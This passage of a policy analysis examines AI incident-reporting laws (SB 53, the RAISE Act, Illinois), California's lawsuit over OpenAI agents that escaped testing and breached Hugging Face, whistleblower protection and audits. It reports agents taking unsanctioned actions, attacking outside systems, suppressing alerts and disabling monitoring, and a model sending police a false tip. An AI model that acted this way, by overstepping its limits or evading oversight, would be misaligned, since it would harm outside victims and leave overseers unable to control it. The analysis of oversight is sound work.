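| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Demonstrably increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Loss of control that causes injury or financial damage | 15 days | Very probably |
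| SB 53 as enacted | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception category |
| RAISE Act, original version | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably, if in force |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Same doubt as under SB 53, if in force |
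| Illinois act | Largely modelled on California and New York | 72 hours | Probably not, if in force |

Legislatures in California and New York started with definitions that would probably have covered the breach, then narrowed them. The Next Web reported that the European Union's reporting rules might also not cover the research model that did most of the work.

### How the reporting channels work

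A developer's report to California's Office of Emergency Services can be very short. Under the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and disclose whether it was using the model internally. It does not have to include logs, a cause or a plan to prevent a repeat, and it may amend the report later. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the breach.

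California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts, which could matter in a case like this one, where a team saw warning signs weeks before the leaders understood them. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period, so a company gains less by delaying its formal conclusion.

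If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI announced the breach publicly before either date, so officials would not have learned of it any sooner under a reporting duty. Such a duty would matter more for incidents that companies keep to themselves. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the public learned only months later.

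The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to people applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. Every category of incident except deception requires harm, so if a model escapes and endangers people but has not yet hurt anyone, the deadline applies only if the event fits the deception category.

The reporting duty also depends on the developer learning of the incident. In *Oversight letter to OpenAI* (Rep. Casar's office), members of Congress describe a British government test in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents involving their models, but it does not require an outside tester that sees one first to report it.

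California's office or Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. Both states keep the reports out of public records.

If companies switch to equivalent federal reporting rules, New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California would not. California's office could therefore miss incidents that companies reported only to the federal government.

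### What companies have reported so far

California had apparently published no count of incident reports by early December 2026. Its first annual summary is due in 2027, and New York's is due in 2028. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the office has received no reports, the public cannot tell whether companies had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them.

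The annual summaries will only partly show whether the reporting duties reach the incidents that matter. So few companies are large frontier developers that a detailed description could easily identify one, even without its name. A careful office in California may therefore publish little more than a count. New York's summaries could be more useful because its office must also include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the law it recommends.

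A count of zero would not mean that few incidents occurred that year. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those either. OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

### How low to set the threshold

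A small state office can read only a limited number of reports. OpenAI describes most cheating by models as simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If companies had to report every shortcut, the office could miss a serious warning among thousands of trivial reports. It would also hold many descriptions of security weaknesses, which thieves might want.

A low threshold could also discourage testing. Developers run hard tests to find dangerous behaviour before they release a model. If each discovery led to a report and perhaps an investigation, a company might test less, or stop looking once it had a good result. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception avoids that problem, and makes sense when the consequences stay inside the test.

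If the reporting threshold is high, officials learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later rules, and near misses are a large part of the evidence about rare disasters. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out the act, and they argue that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

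If the reporting threshold is well chosen, the risk of overload is easy to exaggerate. Suppose five developers each report 80 incidents a year, and an analyst needs two working days for each report. That makes 400 reports and 800 days of work a year, or about four full-time analysts. If each day cost $1,000, an invented figure, the state would spend $800,000 a year. If the reports gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of averting $1 billion in damage, the expected benefit would be $1 million a year.

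The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that officials could avert harm. SB 53 does not let the emergency office order a company to stop a test. Some of the benefit would have to come from the company itself, which must gather the facts before filing a report.

If the law had required a report within 72 hours whenever a model gained unauthorised access to the internet or to another organisation's systems, OpenAI's early warnings in late May would have triggered one about six weeks before the break-in. To write it, staff would have had to ask what the agents were doing and tell someone senior. The leaders of the July response might then have known about the messages before they let the tests resume. Such a rule would not cover ordinary cheating that stays inside a test, and it would not require anyone to prove that a model had deceived its developer.

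### Near-miss reporting in aviation

The warning signs at OpenAI reached one group of people but not those who needed them, and American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew of TWA Flight 514. About six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, that flight hit the same mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

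The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts.

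People report partly because doing so protects them. The FAA does not use the reports to punish those who file them, except when they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover deliberate violations.

In aviation, voluntary reports supplement mandatory ones. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including in-flight fires and flight control failures, even if nobody is hurt. The voluntary system also collects smaller mistakes. Researchers can learn from it how a mistake happens, but not how often, because people choose what to report.

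SB 53 gives developers much less incentive to report. A developer has no duty to report a near miss that falls outside the definition, and if it does tell the state about one, it gains no protection from penalties. The office can pass the report to other agencies, and the facts in it could help the Attorney General show that the developer broke its own framework. The act encourages voluntary reports of critical incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but offers nothing in return for those either.

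Extending aviation's protection to AI companies would carry risks, because a company that runs a dangerous test with reduced safeguards has made a decision, often with money at stake, rather than a slip like a pilot's misreading of an instruction. Immunity could let the company avoid the consequences of that decision by reporting it. A narrower rule could bar the state from using the report as evidence but still let it investigate the conduct and sue.

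The engineers who run the tests are more like pilots than their employers are, because they see the first signs of a problem and may fear blame for a mistake. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only safety staff who report a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger, and an engineer who sees a model briefly reach the internet may not have good grounds to call it either. A neutral body could take such reports in confidence and warn other developers. SB 53 does not list other developers among those who may receive incident reports.

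However, confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, where removing a pilot's name from a report hides one person among hundreds of thousands. There are only a few frontier developers, so a description of the model and the test could identify the company and perhaps the engineer. Engineers would therefore need legal protection from retaliation more than they would need anonymity.

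## Can published safety claims be enforced under other laws?

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but the state still sued the company over the breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Its title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. One of Bonta's main accusations is that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under constant oversight and then failed to do so.

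### How a public statement becomes a liability

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and each is a separate ground for the state to sue. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that a customer relied on what it said, or that anyone lost money. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so the state can enforce many other statutes through this one. "Unfair" covers harmful conduct that no particular statute forbids, and the state's courts have used several tests for it.

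California's Unfair Competition Law can apply to company statements that are not advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' Asian factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that the company had misstated the workers' pay and conditions. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, so the law could apply to them. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether the statements were false.

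By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be liable for a blog post or safety policy that describes its safeguards. SB 53 also bans false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has neither limit. It can also cover the voluntary policies that OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate from their legal frameworks, if the companies use those policies to tell the public what they do.

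As with privacy policies, however, a company can correct an inaccurate statement by changing it. A developer that promises to monitor every experiment but monitors only half can either monitor the rest or openly withdraw the promise.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General begins by alleging that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved deceptively or destructively to complete a task. According to the state, the company put safeguards into the models it released but deliberately left them out or removed them during training and experiments, so the public's safety depended on the test environment and on the people and systems watching it.

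According to California, OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that both were sound. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that the company never set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, reports a more specific allegation that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not watch the models' reasoning live in the relevant training and evaluation environments.

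To win on this point, the state must show that a reader would have taken OpenAI's assurances to cover internal experiments as well as released products, and what "monitoring" would have meant to that reader. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain them through written instructions. OpenAI could argue that automated checks or later reviews of its logs counted as monitoring, but that argument would be weaker for any document where it used the word "continuous".

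Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Breaking a policy that nobody outside the company has read does not deceive the public, but the policy can be evidence of what the company considered adequate. That would help the state argue that the testing was unfair or that a public assurance was untrue.

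The nuisance claim does not depend on any statement by OpenAI. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announcing the suit, objects to making the public pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. Arntz reports that Hugging Face's security team has already spent two weeks working full-time to repair the damage after roughly 17,600 actions by the attacking agents.

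Ten California cities and counties brought a nuisance case against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for the insides of homes while knowing it was poisonous, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. In 2021, an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims against four opioid makers because the governments suing them had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. The link between conduct and harm is more direct in Bonta's suit against OpenAI, because the company's own agents carried out the attack. But according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), the suit appears to be the first in which a state has applied nuisance law to AI agents' behaviour in internal tests, so a court has no close precedent to follow.

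### Whether SB 53 plays any part

The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53 either. Headwaters Wire and Arntz both describe the complaint's main allegations and list only two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. So far, there is no sign that the state relies on a breach of SB 53 as the underlying violation.

It could still do so, by amending the complaint or in a later case. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework under SB 53, that failure would be an unlawful business practice, and the state could seek remedies under the Unfair Competition Law in addition to the SB 53 fine. The most valuable remedy would be a court order, which could require a developer to do what it promised in its framework, or perhaps to stop using a model until it had.

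Private plaintiffs might try the same route. Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53, but the statute preserves remedies under other laws. California's courts have often let people sue for unfair competition over breaches of statutes that gave them no right to sue directly. The plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the breach. A company in Hugging Face's position could probably show a loss, but it would still have to show that a breach of SB 53 caused it.

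### What the state could win

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls.

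It takes 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law to reach SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, but courts have sometimes counted violations in the hundreds of thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under this law and a companion law on false advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations, many of which were individual brochures and other marketing materials.

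The table below shows how much the total could depend on the method of counting. The first three rows use figures from the complaint, and the audience in the last row is invented. Each total would double if both defendants were liable.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
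| Each action by those agents | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading assurance | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

A court is unlikely to treat every action by an agent as a separate business practice. Earlier cases offer more support for counting readers or copies of a statement, but they mostly concerned marketing aimed at buyers, and few people may have read a technical safety policy. Judges must also weigh how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how wealthy the defendant is, which gives them more reason than SB 53 does to set a penalty that matters to a large company.

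The court order could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if it delayed the training of new models, but obtaining it may take years. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, compares the suit with an order that California's motor vehicle department issued in the same month, which took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations. Driverless cars need the department's permission to operate, whereas Bonta has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything.

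### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has not disputed that the July breach happened. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. On the day Bonta sued, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

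The defence that other laboratories have the same problem may help against the nuisance and unfairness claims, where a court would ask whether OpenAI behaved reasonably. Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported uncontrolled behaviour by their own systems, and Mills notes that no state has brought such a claim against them. The defence is weak against the deception claim, because if OpenAI told the public that it watched its models constantly and did not, the statement would be false whatever its rivals did.

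### What the subpoena brought out

Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a continuing inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and if the recipient refuses, the state can ask a judge to enforce it. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, and by then OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

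No disclosure duty had made that number public. OpenAI's voluntary public log listed 28 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If the log and the company's answer to the state count the same kind of event, the log left out about two-thirds of them, though some of those may have been minor.

The state still knows little about most of these cases. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In the lawsuit, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath, which should produce far more than the company has handed over.

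Bonta alleges in the complaint that agents also attacked databases of widely used software code and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. Focal News lists a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, schools and small businesses among the alleged victims, none of them named. The details matter partly because some of these institutions may not know that anyone broke in.

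Compulsory questions worked better than the reporting duty partly because an investigator can ask about any incident, even one that doesn't fit a statutory definition. But an investigator needs a reason to start asking. Bonta's inquiry followed a breach that Hugging Face had detected and announced, so a developer whose agents attacked a less observant target might never have received a subpoena.

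### Other states and the federal government

Other attorneys general also turned to general consumer law. After the breach, 15 states jointly demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have violated "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes". Most of the 15 states have no frontier AI statute.

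These offices already had experience suing OpenAI. Boone counted at least eight states with cases over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users. The Florida Attorney General, for example, is suing under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. That suit concerns a product people use, as consumer law cases usually do, while California's suit applies the same kind of law to a company's internal research.

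CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order, as it did with Facebook.

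Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement the company signed in 2025, when it needed the state's approval to restructure. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Because the state had to accept the terms, OpenAI could not change them alone, whereas it can change its safety framework alone. But California got the agreement only because OpenAI began as a charity, and it has no similar leverage over Google or Meta.

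### A suit built on the developers' warnings

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely only on the Unfair Competition Law and, according to Mills, want a court to freeze the training and deployment of AI models.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of claiming to be safer than it was. The advocacy groups instead mostly accept the developers' statements about danger and argue that going ahead regardless is unlawful. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, in which the company warned that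 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The groups also list reported incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Their case faces more obstacles than the state's. Private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, a condition that California's voters added in 2004. Since 2023, organisations have been able to meet this condition by showing that they diverted staff time to respond to the practice, which may help these groups. They also have to persuade a judge to stop an industry's main activity under a law that does not mention AI, and the judge might well decide that the legislature should make such a large choice.

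### Useful promises or a weak statute?

Supporters of disclosure can find some encouragement in California's suit. OpenAI published a description of its monitoring, which prosecutors could compare with what happened. On this reading, SB 53's low fines matter less than they seem to, because the act is meant to get developers to put their promises in writing so that stronger laws can enforce them.

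The promise at the centre of the case came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, not from SB 53. OpenAI wrote the framework voluntarily and first published it in 2023. The Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance are also decades older than SB 53, so Bonta could have brought nearly the same case if the act had never passed.

The other reading is that the state used older laws because SB 53 was inadequate. By the state's interpretation, the act did not require a report of the breach, and its penalty clause does not provide for a court order. When Bonta's office opened its investigation, he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. Shopifreaks' summary of his remarks does not mention SB 53.

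A prosecutor may have other reasons to leave out a new statute. No court has interpreted SB 53, whereas the Unfair Competition Law has decades of case law, and a dispute over the meaning of "catastrophic risk" could slow down a case unnecessarily. Bonta's decision to leave out SB 53 therefore doesn't prove that a claim under it would have failed. But the statute's weakness explains his decision better than any plan to combine the two laws, particularly since the nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having published anything.

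SB 53 may contribute more to later cases. A large developer can avoid liability for a voluntary promise by withdrawing the document, but it cannot stop publishing the documents that SB 53 requires. Prosecutors will therefore have statements to test even if voluntary disclosure declines.

### The cost to candour

Both November lawsuits use developers' own admissions against them. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers and officials need to know both facts, but a company lawyer might now advise against publishing either.

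Nike reacted in roughly that way. After the 2002 ruling, it decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report, citing the legal risk. It resumed reporting in 2005, with a list of the factories that made its products, but it was under heavy pressure from customers and campaigners to show what it had changed. An AI developer faces less of that pressure from customers, few of whom are asking about its internal experiments.

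How liability affects candour depends on which statements create it. A company can protect itself from a case like Bonta's deception claim by making its assurances accurate. The advocacy groups' approach creates a worse incentive, because a company could reduce its exposure by no longer warning that its products are dangerous. Securities law discourages that silence if the company sells shares, since investors can sue if it hides a serious risk from them. SB 53 also limits how much a large developer can leave out, but it requires only a summary of each risk assessment, which a cautious lawyer can keep very short.

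## Who can check whether a disclosure is true?

The public learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times only because California's prosecutors demanded answers from the company. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban has little force if nobody can tell that a statement is false. California's working group drew this lesson from the tobacco industry. Bommasani and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists.

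Some claims are much harder to check than others. The examples below are invented, but they resemble statements in developers' frameworks and system cards.

| Published claim | Evidence that would settle it | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test before release" | Dated records of the test | No |
| "The model misbehaved in 2 percent of trials" | The same test on the same model | Only if both are public |
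| "We monitor our agents continuously" | Monitoring logs, and attempts to get past the monitor | No |
| "We had no reportable incidents" | Security logs and interviews with staff | Rarely, unless a victim speaks up |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | None, because this is a judgment | Outsiders can only dispute the reasons |

The developer holds most of the evidence of whether a disclosure is true, so anyone who wants to check it needs a legal right to see the records, the developer's permission, or a source inside the developer.

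### California's emergency office

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to send their incident reports to the Attorney General, who can investigate and sue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The September amendments sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal for these reports and for the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

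The office has two positions and $618,000 a year for its SB 53 work, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The two positions are roughly one in a thousand of the office's total, which the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) puts at about 1,900. The money is for the fiscal year that began in July 2026, six months after the act took effect and less than two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

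Legislators had reason to expect the office to cost more. A floor analysis published by the California Legislature (2025) put its ongoing cost at possibly "the low millions of dollars annually", although the administration told Senate budget staff that late amendments had kept the office's costs out of earlier estimates.

Two people may be enough for the present workload. If five large developers each file four summaries a year, two specialists could read all 20 closely. The office has also hired at least one person who knows the subject, a co-author of Singer and colleagues' paper. Two people would probably not be enough if the state also required reports of near misses.

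The office's larger problem is that its staff can read a summary of a risk assessment, but SB 53 gives them no express right to see the assessment itself or question the people who made it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The office can pass a report to the Attorney General, which may be its most useful power.

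The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, received more than three times as much money for SB 53 ($2.2 million, plus eight positions), so California has put more money into pursuing violations than into detecting them. The department's lawyers can subpoena a company's records, but they first need some reason to suspect the company.

### New York's new office

Governor Hochul proposed a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust in January 2026 to oversee New York's AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine says has led in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. Large developers will pay the running costs of its RAISE Act work, so that work should depend less on the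 state's general budget than California's does.

In August 2026 the office was still hiring two of the people who would lead this work. *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), a job notice from the New York State Department of Financial Services, lists the duties as reviewing companies' filings, managing AI experts and preparing the annual report. The companion notice, *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), describes a manager for systems, staff and contractors. Applications closed on 17 September, three and a half months before the act takes effect.

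Both posts pay between $127,507 and $160,911 a year, far less than a frontier developer pays experienced technical staff. The policy post requires ten years of relevant work, including three with AI, though a doctorate can replace seven of the ten. New York may still find good people who prefer public service, but it will probably struggle to keep them.

New York's office also has no right to read unredacted documents, but it could partly make up for this by using its rulemaking power to require more detail in the filings, such as the dates of tests and the names of outside evaluators. Its staff would then have specific facts to check.

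### What employees may report

Employees can often tell that a published claim is false without asking anyone for records. SB 53 helps them mainly by making more kinds of conduct illegal. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, but before SB 53, a company that misdescribed its safety practices had not necessarily broken any law. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the whistleblower law now protects any employee who reports to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe that a company has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or broken its own framework.

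Suppose a company says in its framework that it monitors its agents continuously, but an engineer on the product team knows that the monitor is off at weekends. The engineer can report this to the Attorney General, and does not need to be on the safety team or prove that anyone was in danger.

When an employee reports a danger that involves no violation of law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this definition could cover a large share of a company's staff, including everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Employees may not know whether they are covered until a court decides.

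Late amendments produced much of this narrowing. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised them for limiting who qualifies and weakening safeguards. The July draft protected any employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, without requiring a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. It also covered contractors, whom frontier developers often hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses.

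The amendments loosened one condition. The July draft defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 100 deaths, and the act lowered the figure to 50. An employee who foresees 40 deaths still has no protection under this part of the act, and few people inside a company could estimate such a number with confidence.

Business groups objected to the same wording for the opposite reason. In a letter reproduced by the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law sets a clear standard, illegal conduct, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They have a point about clarity, but protecting only reports of illegal conduct would discourage warnings about dangers that legislators had not foreseen.

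The July draft also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety evaluators from going to the authorities. This would have helped expose false disclosures, because evaluators know whether a company has described their results fairly. The enacted law gives evaluators no protection from retaliation, and a company can end a critical evaluator's access to its models.

The state's fines for retaliation are small, at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a covered employee can seek damages for any harm suffered, as well as a court order and legal fees. The damages could be large for someone who loses unvested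 shares in a fast-growing AI company.

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still lose in court if their identity leaks and the company retaliates. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credits the act with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of their rights.

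New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. However, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general law already protects contractors and people who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger doesn't threaten a minimum number of deaths. A contractor in New York may therefore have more protection than one in California.

It is not yet public whether employees in California have used these rights. The Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of their reports each year from 1 January 2027, but the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

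### Why two of the three laws have no audit

An outside auditor could see records that regulators lack, without an employee having to take a risk. California's legislators added annual audits to SB 53 in July 2025, following the working group's advice on third-party assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed them until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Two months later legislators removed the audits, and the only reason the committee gave was to address opponents' concerns.

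Early versions of New York's bill also required an audit, but MultiState reports that the final act does not. Governor Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's, which by then had no audit requirement.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, two years earlier than California had planned. With access to internal records, auditors could fairly easily establish whether a company ran a promised test on the promised date. To check the result, they would have to rerun the test, which takes expertise, computing power and access to the same version of the model. If the company promised only to keep risk acceptable, auditors can confirm that the right people met and signed a decision, but they would learn little about the risk from that.

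Audits may also lead a company to promise less, because they make a breach easier to prove. In the earlier model of a developer's incentives, suppose an audit raises the chance of being caught from 2 to 20 percent per unit of strictness. With a fine of $3 million, the strictness of the developer's promises falls only from 9.94 to 9.4. With a fine of $100 million, the developer would promise nothing. At the fines now in these laws, audits would probably weaken promises only slightly, but a state that wanted both audits and heavy fines would also need a legal minimum for strictness.

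### Who could do the work, and who pays

Accounting firms know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures, but few of their staff can judge an experiment on a frontier model. Specialist evaluators such as METR can judge the experiments but are less experienced at testing procedures. Government institutes have some of both skills, though they may not want to audit a private company. A good audit team would probably need people from several of these backgrounds.

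The pool of experts is small, and they move between jobs. Singer and colleagues list two people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* and now work at developers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The first is Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's working group. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the work. But an auditor who hopes to join a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it, and a ban on financial interests may not cover a job the developer has not yet offered.

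Payment by the audited company is the better-known threat to an auditor's independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

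An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the problem can persist even without consulting fees. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

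Illinois limits financial ties and fees, but it still lets the company choose and pay its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The market for AI audits will also have very few buyers. If a specialist firm audits three developers, losing one over a harsh report could cost it a third of its audit income.

The Gujarat remedy would suit frontier AI fairly well. A state could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a pool funded by large developers, who will also cover the costs of New York's office. Repeating the measurements would be harder, since an AI test may need the developer's own computers.

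### What outsiders can work out from public documents

Researchers and watchdogs cannot compel companies to disclose anything, yet they have produced most of the public evidence about compliance so far. They can compare a framework with a system card, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, or compare two versions of a framework to see what a company has removed. They can also run public tests on a released model. These methods work well for finding contradictions and omissions, but they would not catch a false claim that is consistent across all of a company's documents.

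Outsiders have struggled even to establish which companies SB 53 covers, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for training. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. It did not count Anthropic, which had already published a framework to comply with the law. New York will partly solve this problem by publishing a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the list will omit any company that wrongly believes it is exempt.

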